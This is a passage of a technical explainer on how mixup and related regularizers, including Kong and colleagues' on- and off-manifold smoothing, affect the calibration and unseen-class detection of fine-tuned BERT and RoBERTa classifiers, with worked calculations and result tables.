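Mixup lowers a classifier's confidence mainly through its soft labels. This usually improves calibration because fine-tuned encoders tend to be overconfident. But mixup doesn't adjust the size of the reduction to the classifier's error rate, so too much mixing can leave the classifier underconfident, meaning it is right more often than its confidence implies.

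### Why soft labels limit the logits

With one-hot labels, widening the gap between the logits of a correctly classified text always lowers the loss, but with mixed labels a wide gap raises it. If a model gives two reviews large logits in opposite directions, it also makes confident predictions for most mixtures of them, even though the label may be 70% positive and 30% negative.

We can calculate the effect of final-vector mixing exactly, because the logits of a mixture are the weighted average of the logits of its two texts. Suppose there are two equally common classes, λ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the encoder separates the training set perfectly, with the same gap g between the two logits of every text. Half of all pairs contain two texts of the same class, so their mixtures have a gap of g and a one-hot label. In the other half, the mixture has a gap of (2λ − 1)g in favour of the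 first text's class, and the label gives that class a probability of λ. The table shows the average cross-entropy for three values of g.

| Gap between logits | Confidence on a real text | Loss without mixup | Loss with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.320 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 0.030 | 0.274 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.320 |

Without mixup, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but with mixup it is lowest at a gap of about 3.5. At a gap of 6, the model gives the first class in a mixture with λ = 0.7 a probability of 92% instead of 70%. Errors like this raise the loss more than the wider gap lowers it on same-class pairs.

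Measurements on RoBERTa fit this account. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it with ordinary cross-entropy loss, its test loss fell at first and then rose. The weights near its output also grew larger than in models trained with regularization, and larger weights there produce larger logits.

### Why the reduction can overshoot

The best gap in this calculation depends on the distribution of λ and slightly on the number of classes (with 20 classes, the best confidence is 98%), but not on the classifier's accuracy on new text. A classifier with 97% confidence is overconfident if it gets 90% of new reviews right, and underconfident if it gets 99% right.

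The labels themselves show the same mismatch. With K equally common classes, a text's partner has the same class with probability 1/K, and the largest number in the mixed label is then 1. Otherwise it is the larger of λ and 1 − λ, which averages 0.75 when λ is uniform. The overall average is therefore

1/K + 0.75(1 − 1/K)

This is 0.875 for two classes and 0.76 for 20. Smaller values of α bring it closer to 1. The table gives the average for three text tasks, next to the accuracy that Kim and colleagues measured for RoBERTa without mixup.

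| Task | Classes | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 97% | 91% | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| TREC | 6 | 95% | 85% | 79% | 97.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 94% | 83% | 76% | 86.0% |

TREC is the easiest of the three tasks for RoBERTa, but its mixed labels are softer than those of SST-2 because it has more classes. The averages don't predict confidence on ordinary text, since a network can learn to be unsure only about mixtures. In practice, it doesn't seem to separate mixtures from real examples completely. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *RegMixup* that λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so a network trained with mixup is almost never trained on an unmixed example and learns to predict softened labels for everything.

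In their image experiments, the outcome depended on the task. After training, they fitted a temperature T to each network, which was above 1 if the network was overconfident and below 1 if it was underconfident.

| Images | Network | Accuracy with mixup | T without mixup | T with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 97.0% | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 1.51 | 0.82 |
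| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 82.6% | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.2% | 1.19 | 1.06 |

Mixup lowered confidence in every case. The same setting, α = 0.3, lowered it too far on CIFAR-10, where the networks were rarely wrong, but not on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet network used α = 0.1.

*RegMixup* keeps a loss on unmixed examples and adds the mixup loss to it:

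loss = CE(clean example) + η × CE(mixed example)

where CE is cross-entropy and η is usually 1. The clean term again rewards wide gaps, so it dilutes the effect of the soft labels. In the two-class calculation above, adding an equal clean loss raises the best gap from 3.5 to 4.3 and the confidence from 97% to 98.6%. On CIFAR-10, the fitted temperature of the Wide ResNet rose from 0.73 to 1.12, so the network went from clearly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Its accuracy also rose, from 97.0% to 97.5%. With the clean loss in place, Pinto and colleagues got the best accuracy from α = 10 or 20, which produces mostly near-even mixtures. The price is training time, about 1.5 times that of ordinary training compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

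### The first experiments on mixup and calibration

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained several image networks with and without mixup, on datasets ranging from small photographs and pictures of clothing to ImageNet. They also compared mixup with label smoothing and with a loss that penalizes confident predictions. Mixup generally gave the lowest ECE of the three, and the best values of α were between 0.2 and 0.4. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network had an ECE of 4.9% without mixup, 3.5% with α = 0.5 and 9.1% with α = 1.

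The CIFAR-10 network trained with α = 1 was 96% accurate but had an ECE of 10%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 86%, which is still above the average largest label weight of 77.5% for ten classes.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on text by mixing word embeddings in a small convolutional network. ECE fell on all three datasets, which were film reviews, longer reviews from IMDB and the TREC questions. They left out BERT and similar models because they wanted to study calibration rather than reach the highest accuracy. Mixup can therefore help a text classifier, but this network started from pretrained word vectors and had no pretrained encoder.

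They also tested whether the benefit came from the mixed inputs or the mixed labels by blending two images as usual but giving the result the one-hot label of the image with the larger share. Most of the calibration benefit disappeared. Collins and colleagues later found that even random labels on mixed pictures improved calibration, which also suggests that the benefit comes from the labels. Soft labels alone are not enough, though. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing raised ECE from 2.3% to 8.9%, almost as much as mixup with α = 1 did.

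Mixed inputs probably also help by making the training set hard to memorize, since the same mixture rarely appears twice. When Thulasidasan and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, the ordinary network's training loss fell to almost zero, but with mixup the loss stayed well above zero and ECE showed no upward trend. This matters for fine-tuned encoders because their calibration gets worse with many passes over a small dataset.

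Later work has confirmed that α must be chosen carefully. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, argued that mixup does not necessarily improve calibration. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence falls quickly as α grows, and *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) likewise found that large values tend to produce underconfidence. Lowering confidence is still useful when a model is overconfident enough to begin with. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), smaller image networks learned to imitate larger ones on mixed images, and one of the smaller networks matched the accuracy of an overconfident large network with better calibration.

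### Noise and unseen classes

A mixup network trains only on points between real examples, so its behaviour elsewhere is an open question. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, then tested it on random noise and photographs of other things. They measured how well confidence separated these from familiar photographs using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%.

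Mixup raised the AUROC from 73.3% to 95.9% on noise and from 80.6% to 83.3% on unseen classes. Temperature scaling of the ordinary network lowered its scores to 54.2% and 56.2%, respectively. That drop is surprisingly large, since dividing every logit by the same number usually changes the ranking of images by confidence only a little.

In another test, Thulasidasan and colleagues moved familiar images further and further in a random direction. The mixup network's accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's, and its confidence fell too. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first but rose again as the images became noisier.

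Pinto and colleagues got the opposite result on unseen classes. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested how well its confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Mixup reduced the AUROC from 96.0% to 87.5%, which they attribute to the network having low confidence on all images, including familiar ones. Adding the clean loss raised the AUROC to 96.7%. The two studies used different images and networks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Mixup lowered confidence on unfamiliar images in both studies, but confidence on familiar images must also stay high for the two to be separated.

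### A theorem on dimension and sample size

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that mixup can improve or worsen calibration depending on the number of dimensions per training example. Their data come from two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of p numbers that vary normally, with standard deviation σ, around a class centre. The centre is θ for one class and −θ for the other. From n examples, the classifier estimates the centre as

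θ̂ = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) / n

and gives the class y = 1 a probability of

1 / [1 + exp(−2θ̂ᵀx / σ²)]

The mixup version calculates θ̂ from mixed inputs and mixed labels, averaged over all pairs and all values of λ.

In this model, mixup does little more than shrink the logits. Averaging the product of mixed input and mixed label over all pairs gives θ̂ times the average of λ² + (1 − λ)², plus a negligible term. For uniform λ this average is 2/3, so mixup reduces every logit by a third, as temperature scaling with T = 1.5 would.

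Whether that is the right amount depends on p/n. Each coordinate of θ̂ contains some sampling noise, and together the p coordinates add about σ²p/n to its squared length. This inflates the logits without making them more informative. To restore calibration, one would have to multiply them by roughly

‖θ‖² / (‖θ‖² + σ²p/n)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Suppose ‖θ‖ and σ are both 1. With one dimension for every 100 examples, the right factor is 0.99, so cutting the logits by a third makes the classifier underconfident. With one dimension for every two examples, the right factor is 2/3, which is what mixup with uniform λ provides. With two dimensions per example it is 1/3, and mixup removes only part of the overconfidence.

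Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that for large p and n, with p/n in a certain range and ‖θ‖ bounded, some Beta distribution for λ gives a lower ECE than ordinary training, with probability approaching 1. If p/n is close enough to zero, every fixed Beta distribution gives a higher ECE. When the classes are far enough apart, the benefit of adding a little mixup increases with p/n. They also proved that mixup still helps after a domain shift, as long as the shift doesn't move the classes much further apart along θ, which makes sense because better-separated classes justify higher confidence.

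In tests with fully connected networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup with α = 1 lowered the ECE of large networks and sometimes raised that of small ones.

The theorem doesn't cover BERT because it applies to a classifier computed with a single averaging formula, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained network step by step. It is also unclear what p should be for BERT. For the 7,010 newsgroup texts that Kong and colleagues used, the ratio of p to the number of texts is almost 16,000 if p counts all 110 million weights, but 0.11 if it counts only the 768 numbers in the final vector. An extension of the proof allows the inputs to be complicated functions of normally distributed variables, but it requires a good approximation of the inverse function. The main result only guarantees that a suitable distribution for λ exists, so a practitioner still has to find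 α by experiment.

### Mixup and ensembles of image networks

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, which tends to correct overconfidence. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that adding mixup to an ensemble made its calibration much worse on images.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members lowers confidence whenever the members disagree about the predicted class. Suppose one network gives a review a 90% chance of being positive and another gives it 30%, so the second is 70% confident that the review is negative. Their average confidence is 80%, but the ensemble predicts "positive" with only 60% confidence. Averaging also usually raises accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) proves for two classes that an average of calibrated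 classifiers is underconfident unless they all make the same predictions, and that the effect grows with their disagreement. If mixup has already made each member underconfident, averaging makes the underconfidence worse.

Wen and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet using mixup with α = 1 and several kinds of ensemble. BatchEnsemble saves resources by sharing most weights among its four members, while a deep ensemble consists of four separately trained networks. CAMixup is their corrected version of mixup. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

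| Ensemble | Images | No mixup | Mixup | CAMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100 | 2.8% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 2.1% | 9.4% | 5.2% |

Mixup raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points in all four cases. On ImageNet, it raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%. Ensembles trained with label smoothing also became worse calibrated, which suggests that the soft labels are responsible.

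CAMixup turns mixing on or off separately for each class. After each epoch, it measures accuracy and average confidence for every class on held-out images. If accuracy is higher than confidence, the network is already underconfident on that class, so CAMixup turns mixing off for that class in the next epoch. Otherwise, mixing is on. With BatchEnsemble, mixing was on for the car and ship classes, which are easy to recognize, in fewer than 10% of the 250 epochs, and for the cat and dog classes in more than 80%.

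The correction made BatchEnsemble better calibrated than it was without mixup, and reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with ordinary mixup. It only partly fixed the problem for deep ensembles, as the table shows. Wen and colleagues also note that all examples of a class share the same setting, and leave text to later work.

### RoBERTa with mixup and ensembles

Kim and colleagues provide the closest counterpart for text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with final-vector mixing, choosing α from 0.1, 0.5 and 1 by accuracy rather than calibration. They also tested a penalized loss, which replaces cross-entropy with the Brier loss (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label) and adds a small penalty for confident predictions. The table gives ECE with the full training sets, averaged over five runs.

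| Training method | TREC | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.41% | 4.13% | 9.51% |
| Cross-entropy + mixup | 1.55% | 3.61% | 8.72% |
| Cross-entropy + ensemble | 2.09% | 3.10% | 7.90% |
| Penalized loss | 1.35% | 3.21% | 6.75% |
| Penalized loss + mixup | 1.95% | 2.12% | 5.13% |
| Penalized loss + mixup + ensemble | 2.78% | 1.56% | 3.67% |

Mixup alone lowered ECE on all three tasks, but by less than a tenth on 20 Newsgroups, where it was highest. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tenth of the training data, and again with BERT. Mixup lowered ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but with BERT on the full SST-2 data, ECE rose from 5.2% to 5.9%.

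With a tenth of the data, mixup lowered RoBERTa's ECE on TREC from 4.08% to 2.23%. However, mixup alone and mixup with the penalized loss have identical accuracy, ECE and cross-entropy in this setting, so one set of results is probably a copying error.

On SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, the full combination had the lowest ECE, which seems to contradict Wen and colleagues. This is probably because the RoBERTa models were much more overconfident to begin with, so some overconfidence remained for each method to remove. The comparison isn't exact, because Kim and colleagues report no ECE for an ensemble with mixup but without the penalized loss.

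TREC looks more like the image results. Each addition to the penalized loss raised ECE, from 1.35% to 1.95% and then to 2.78%, the last of which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A plausible explanation is oversmoothing, which means using too many methods that lower confidence at once. Comparing ECE with the error rate helps check this, because overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate. The full combination was wrong on 2.56% of the questions, so at least 0.22 points of its 2.78% ECE must come from underconfidence. For BERT, the same combination had an error rate of 2.21% and an ECE of 2.82%, so the minimum is 0.61 points, though the true amounts could be much larger in both cases.

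Mixup may also have strengthened the ensemble's effect. Kim and colleagues found that ensemble members fine-tuned on the full data made very similar predictions, and that both mixup and the penalized loss made them disagree more. Rahaman and Thiery's result implies that confidence drops more when members disagree more.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the TREC figures. The test set has only 500 questions, and the full combination got about 13 wrong. Chance alone would typically change that number by three or four, or about 0.7 points, which is half of the rise from 1.35% to 2.78%. Cross-entropy on the test data was also lower with the full combination (0.115) than with the penalized loss alone (0.121).

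A model with lower cross-entropy can still be mildly underconfident, because overconfidence raises cross-entropy much more than underconfidence does. If a two-class classifier is right 97.5% of the time, always reporting 95% confidence raises its cross-entropy by 0.008 compared with reporting 97.5%, while always reporting 99.9% raises it by 0.057. Oversmoothing probably explains part of the result on TREC, but determining how much would require a reliability diagram for the full combination.

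Kim and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, so their results don't show whether mixup does anything that a fitted temperature couldn't. The answer isn't obvious, because Wang and colleagues found that temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of mixup networks, according to *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023). In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023), Chidambaram and Ge study where temperature scaling falls short. Kim and colleagues also did not test calibration under domain shift.

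### Recognizing and correcting underconfidence

A reliability diagram can reveal underconfidence, which ECE alone cannot do because it ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy. The diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For example, a point at 80% confidence and 92% accuracy means the model could have been more confident in those predictions. Wen and colleagues, like Rahaman and Thiery, plot accuracy minus confidence instead, so underconfident bins lie above zero.

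Some bins may lie above the diagonal and others below it, and a bin with only a few predictions can fall on either side by chance. For a small test set such as TREC, comparing overall accuracy with average confidence first is safer. A fitted temperature below 1 also suggests underconfidence, and an ECE above the error rate means that at least one bin is underconfident.

The simplest remedy is a smaller α. A practitioner can train with a few values, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and compare accuracy with average confidence on held-out data. Choosing α by accuracy alone can miss the problem, since Thulasidasan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with α = 0.4 and α = 1 were almost equally accurate. But selecting for low ECE alone can favour a less accurate model, as Pinto and colleagues point out. A reasonable compromise is to pick the best-calibrated model among those with similar accuracy.

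If a smaller α reduces accuracy too much, the next thing to try is adding a loss on clean examples. Class-by-class mixing makes sense when the reliability diagram differs a lot between classes, but it needs enough held-out examples of each class, and its results so far are on images.

It also helps to remove other methods that lower confidence, such as label smoothing, a confidence penalty or an ensemble, unless a comparison with and without each one shows that it helps. For ensembles, Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' probabilities first and then fitting a single temperature to the average. Calibrating each member separately doesn't work as well, because averaging then lowers confidence again. On small image datasets, fitting the temperature last cut ECE by up to half compared with an ordinary ensemble.

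## Smoothing on and off the data manifold

A straight-line mixture of two texts can land far from any real text, and mixup provides no training examples that belong to none of the classes. Kong and colleagues tried to address both problems when fine-tuning BERT. For each training text, their method creates two artificial points. The first, called an on-manifold sample, is extremely close to the text and has a slightly softened label. They expect it to stay in the region where real texts lie. The second, called an off-manifold sample, is somewhat further away. They expect it to leave that region, and the classifier should be as uncertain as possible about it.

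### The three-part loss

The method moves the word embeddings that enter BERT. Let x be all the embeddings of a text, y its one-hot label and p(x) the predicted probabilities. The loss for one text is

loss = CE(y, p(x)) + w₁ KL(y′, p(x′)) − w₂ H(p(x″))

where x′ is the on-manifold sample, y′ its softened label and x″ the off-manifold sample. Kong and colleagues set both weights, w₁ and w₂, to 1 in all their experiments.

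CE is the ordinary cross-entropy on the real text. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the softened label. It differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that depends on the label, so minimizing it is the same as training on a soft label. H is the entropy of the prediction:

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and largest when all classes get equal shares. Subtracting it from the loss trains the classifier to spread probability more evenly across classes at x″.

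### One training step

Each training step goes as follows, with the default settings:

1. Take a batch of texts, usually 32, and pick a random partner for each one from the same batch.
2. To start the on-manifold sample, add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every coordinate of the text's embeddings.
3. Run this point through BERT and compute how each input coordinate affects the distance between its feature vector and the partner's.
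4. Move every coordinate by 0.0001 in the direction that reduces the distance. If a coordinate ends up more than 0.0001 from its original value, move it back to that limit.
5. Give the result the label 0.9y + 0.1ỹ, where ỹ is the partner's label.
6. To start the off-manifold sample, add a random number between −0.001 and 0.001 to every coordinate of the original embeddings.
7. Move every coordinate by 0.001 in the direction that raises the cross-entropy for the true class, then bring the point to the surface of a box of radius 0.001 around the text. On the surface, at least one coordinate is exactly 0.001 from its original value.
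8. Run the text and both samples through the classifier, compute the three-part loss and update the weights.

Steps 4 and 7 use only the sign of the gradient, so every coordinate moves by the same amount. This kind of step comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. Several smaller steps could find better points, but Kong and colleagues found that one was enough.

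In practice, the on-manifold and off-manifold samples both lie on the surfaces of their boxes, although the steps only require the on-manifold sample to be inside its box. A coordinate reaches the edge of the box whenever it starts on the side it is moving toward, which happens about half the time. A newsgroup text of 150 tokens has 150 × 768 = 115,200 coordinates, so tens of thousands of them reach the edge. The two samples therefore differ only in their radius, which is larger for the off-manifold sample, and in the direction of the step.

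The extra points greatly increase the computation needed for training. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward pass to compute the predictions and one backward pass to compute the gradients. This method needs a forward and a backward pass to find each sample, then another of each to train on it. This adds four forward and four backward passes, provided the partner's features come from the pass on the real texts. Finding the samples requires gradients only for the inputs, not the weights, so a training step probably takes between four and five times as much computation as usual.

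### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each text is a point whose two coordinates are its features. The text x = (0.8, 0.2) belongs to class A, and its partner (0.2, 0.8) belongs to class B. The logit of A minus the logit of B is 8 × (first coordinate − second coordinate). This is 4.8 for x, so the classifier is 99.2% confident in A. To make the steps visible, the radii are 0.02 and 0.2, which keeps the default ratio of one to ten.

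Suppose the on-manifold sample starts at the random point (0.81, 0.205). Lowering the first coordinate and raising the second brings the point closer to the partner's direction, so the step moves it to (0.79, 0.225). The second coordinate may not exceed 0.22, so the final point is (0.79, 0.22). The classifier is 99.0% confident in A there, but the label is 90% A and 10% B, so this part of the loss lowers its confidence.

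Suppose the off-manifold sample starts at (0.9, 0.25). Lowering the first coordinate and raising the second increases the cross-entropy for class A, so a step of 0.2 in each coordinate leads to (0.7, 0.45). Limiting the second coordinate to 0.4 moves the sample to (0.7, 0.4), on the surface of the box. The classifier is 91.7% confident there. The entropy of its prediction is 0.29, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two classes, so the entropy reward pushes the prediction toward 50%.

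| Point | Position | Confidence in A | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | (0.8, 0.2) | 99.2% | 100% |
| On-manifold sample | (0.79, 0.22) | 99.0% | 90% |
| Off-manifold sample | (0.7, 0.4) | 91.7% | 50% |

In this example, both samples moved in the same direction because moving toward a partner from the other class also raises the loss. In a real network, with many more coordinates and classes, the directions will usually differ more, but they may still overlap when the partner has a different label.

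### The sign of the distance

There is a problem with the distance in step 3. The formula that Kong and colleagues give for it is

D(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Unlike a distance, it is largest for identical vectors, so minimizing it, as the algorithm does, moves the sample away from its partner. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine similarity between x and its partner is 0.471. Stepping toward the partner raises it to 0.494, but following the printed formula moves x to (0.82, 0.185) and lowers the similarity to 0.450.

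Replacing D with 1 − D solves the problem. The conference version by Kong and colleagues keeps the preprint's formula and the minus sign in the update. The error may be only in the notation, and the experiments may have used the right sign. Anyone who reuses the method should check this in the released code, which Kong and colleagues last updated in November 2020, according to the project's index page on Ecosyste.ms, *Calibrated-BERT-Fine-Tuning*.

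It is unclear how much the direction matters. If the sign was wrong, each sample moved away from its partner while receiving a tenth of the partner's label, and the method still worked well. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* mentions studies in which random perturbations improved performance about as much as adversarial ones. Kong and colleagues did not try random directions, a test that would have shown whether the partner's features contribute anything.

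Cosine similarity is also a rough measure of closeness in BERT. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to Remove* that BERT's word vectors lie in a narrow cone, so the average similarity between random pairs of words is well above zero. If the feature vectors behave the same way, two texts may have a high similarity without being related.

### Differences from mixup and virtual adversarial training

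In straight-line mixup, the label changes in proportion to the position, so a point 30% of the way to the partner gets 30% of the partner's label. Here the label always includes 10% of the partner's, however far the point has moved. With a radius of 0.0001, a word's vector moves by only about 0.002 in total, while the vectors of two different words are typically about 1 apart. Mixup would give a point that close to the original only about 0.2% of the partner's label.

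The method also avoids the problem of matching positions between texts. The partner affects the sample only through its feature vector, so padding, separators and unrelated words never blend. Manifold intrusion, in which a point lands on a text of a third class and gets the wrong label, is also unlikely because the points stay so close to real texts.

Virtual adversarial training, an older smoothing method, searches for a small change to the input that alters the prediction as much as possible, then trains the network to keep its prediction the same despite that change. It doesn't mix in a second example or soften the label, so a confident network can stay confident. In Kong and colleagues' comparison, it lowered ECE on 15 newsgroups only from 9.2% to 9.1%.

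Virtual adversarial training encourages the network to keep its original answer when an input is slightly perturbed, while the off-manifold term encourages it to spread its probability evenly at very similar points. Kong and colleagues tried perturbation sizes from 0.00001 to 0.001 for virtual adversarial training, and the largest equals the radius of the off-manifold sample, so the two goals conflict at that distance. Spreading probability evenly could be a drawback for misspelled text, which often still has a clear label.

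The name "smoothing" fits only the on-manifold term, which discourages large changes in the prediction near a real text. The off-manifold term requires the prediction to change from near certainty to an even split within a very short distance.

### Scoring the detection of unseen classes

Kong and colleagues tested whether low confidence identifies texts from unseen classes. They mixed familiar test texts with unseen-class texts, and flagged every text whose confidence was below a threshold. For each threshold they computed the F1 score:

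F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are from unseen classes, and recall is the share of unseen-class texts that get flagged. The final score, the normalized bounded area under the calibration curve (NBAUCC), is the average F1 over 50 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50, reported in percent.

They prefer NBAUCC to AUROC because AUROC depends only on how the texts rank by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a familiar text gets higher confidence than an unseen-class one. Suppose two familiar texts have confidences of 90% and 95%, and two unseen-class texts have 80% and 85%. AUROC is 100% because both familiar texts rank above both unseen-class texts, but the confidence on the unseen-class texts is far too high. NBAUCC is 0 because no threshold up to 0.50 flags any text. If the confidences on the unseen-class texts fall to 10% and 15%, AUROC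 stays at 100% and NBAUCC rises to 77%.

The upper limit of 0.50 makes the score hard to use with few classes. A two-class classifier always has a confidence of at least 50%, so it scores 0 however well it separates the texts. F1 also depends on the proportion of unseen-class texts in the mixture, so scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable.

Lowering confidence on every input can also raise the score without improving the ranking. Temperature scaling usually changes the ranking only slightly, yet it raised the score from 21.65 to 32.64 for a newsgroup classifier with film reviews as the unseen-class data. Mixing word embeddings gave a similar score (31.84), and mixing final vectors gave a lower one (26.08).

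Kong and colleagues used newsgroup messages, scientific articles from Web of Science and questions from Yahoo! Answers. For each collection, the unseen-class texts came either from classes left out of training or from a different dataset. The table compares their full method with ordinary BERT and with whichever of the seven other methods they tested did best in that row.

| Training classes | Unseen-class texts | BERT | Best other method | Both terms |
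|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 2.66 | 8.78 | 9.69 |
| 20 newsgroups | Film reviews (SST-2) | 21.65 | 47.00 | 63.92 |
| 100 scientific fields | 34 other fields | 23.12 | 28.12 | 35.60 |
| 134 scientific fields | News (AG News) | 49.84 | 58.48 | 71.13 |
| 8 question topics | 2 other topics | 8.35 | 13.78 | 14.94 |
| 10 question topics | Reviews (Yelp) | 13.88 | 23.47 | 29.40 |

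The full method had the highest score on all six. Its gains over the next-best method were smallest for the newsgroups and question topics left out of training, at about one point each. Film reviews differ from newsgroup messages in style and length as well as topic, so a classifier could detect them from style and length alone. It can't rely on those differences when the unseen topics come from the same collection as the training data.

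In four of the six rows, the best other method was a confidence penalty, which rewards entropy on the real training texts. It is the closest comparison for the off-manifold term because it applies the same kind of reward without creating artificial points. With film reviews as the unseen-class data, it scored 47.00, so rewarding entropy on real texts accounts for much of the improvement over BERT.

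### What each term contributes

Kong and colleagues repeated the newsgroup experiments with one term at a time, and tried four radii for the on-manifold term. The table also includes their results for label smoothing. "Unseen" is the NBAUCC score. The unseen-class data are the other five newsgroups for the 15-class classifier and film reviews for the 20-class classifier.

| Method | 15 classes: accuracy | ECE | Unseen | 20 classes: accuracy | ECE | Unseen |
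|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.42% | 9.24% | 2.66 | 84.55% | 11.61% | 21.65 |
| Label smoothing | 87.54% | 4.35% | 5.70 | 85.02% | 6.15% | 41.08 |
| Off-manifold term only | 86.48% | 6.51% | 6.22 | 83.90% | 7.98% | 55.40 |
| On-manifold term only, radius 0.00001 | 87.61% | 4.69% | 3.83 | 85.39% | 6.35% | 35.70 |
| On-manifold term only, radius 0.0001 | 87.93% | 4.48% | 5.33 | 85.12% | 6.76% | 43.87 |
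| On-manifold term only, radius 0.001 | 88.29% | 3.52% | 7.39 | 85.69% | 4.43% | 38.00 |
| On-manifold term only, radius 0.01 | 88.73% | 2.77% | 7.94 | 85.60% | 5.00% | 35.80 |
| Both terms, default radii | 87.44% | 3.69% | 9.69 | 84.53% | 4.43% | 63.92 |

The off-manifold term mostly helps to detect unseen classes. With film reviews as the unseen-class data, it raised the score to 55.40 on its own, compared with 43.87 for the on-manifold term alone at its default radius. Using both terms raised it to 63.92. The advantage doesn't depend entirely on the upper threshold limit of 0.50. With thresholds up to 1, BERT scored 42.86, the off-manifold term alone 63.73 and both terms 66.36. By that measure, the on-manifold term adds little to the off-manifold term.

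For calibration on familiar texts, the on-manifold term seems to work better alone than with the off-manifold term. With 15 classes and a radius of 0.01, it had an ECE of 2.77%, compared with 3.69% for the two terms together, and was 1.3 points more accurate. With 20 classes and a radius of 0.001, its ECE matched that of the two terms together and its accuracy was 1.2 points higher. This comparison slightly favours the on-manifold term, because these radii gave the best test results of the four in the table, and the best radius differed between the datasets. Kong and colleagues conclude that the two terms need joint tuning.

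They also write that removing the off-manifold term reduces the detection score on 15 newsgroups only from 9.69 to 7.94, but that comparison also changes the on-manifold radius to 0.01. With the default radius, the score falls to 5.33.

At the two smallest radii, the on-manifold term gives results close to those of label smoothing, and there is a simple reason why it might. If the sample is so close to the text that the classifier gives nearly the same prediction for both, training on the labels y and 0.9y + 0.1ỹ is equivalent to training twice on their average:

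0.95y + 0.05ỹ

Because partners are chosen at random, ỹ averages to the class frequencies over many steps. With 15 equally common classes, the average label assigns 95.3% to the true class and spreads the other 4.7% over the rest. This is label smoothing with a value of 0.047, close to the lower of the two values, 0.05 and 0.1, that Kong and colleagues tried for label smoothing itself.

They argue that their softened labels are more adaptive than label smoothing because each involves at most two classes. The table suggests this makes little difference at the default radius. On 15 classes, ECE was 4.48% with the on-manifold term and 4.35% with label smoothing. On 20 classes, it was 6.76% with the on-manifold term and 6.15% with label smoothing. The on-manifold term had clearly lower ECE than label smoothing only at radii of 0.001 and 0.01, where the classifier can more easily give different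 predictions for the sample and the text.

### Sensitivity to the radii

The method is fairly insensitive to the on-manifold radius. When Kong and colleagues varied the radius with both terms in place, results were stable between 0.00001 and 0.01, and accuracy started to fall above 0.1. The share of the partner's label mostly affects ECE, which started to rise when the share exceeded 0.2.

The off-manifold radius requires more care. If it is too small, ECE rises sharply because the entropy reward applies to points very close to real text and makes the classifier underconfident. If it is too large, the classifier detects unseen classes less well, and Kong and colleagues describe the regularization as too weak. This is probably because the classifier can easily tell such distorted points from real text, so it learns to be uncertain about them without changing its other predictions.

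A practitioner therefore has to choose this radius by experiment. ECE on held-out texts from the training classes can show when the radius is too small, but not when it is too large. Detecting that requires some texts from unseen classes. These should come from a different source than the final test texts, or the result will look better than it would on classes that are truly new.

### Are the samples on and off a manifold?

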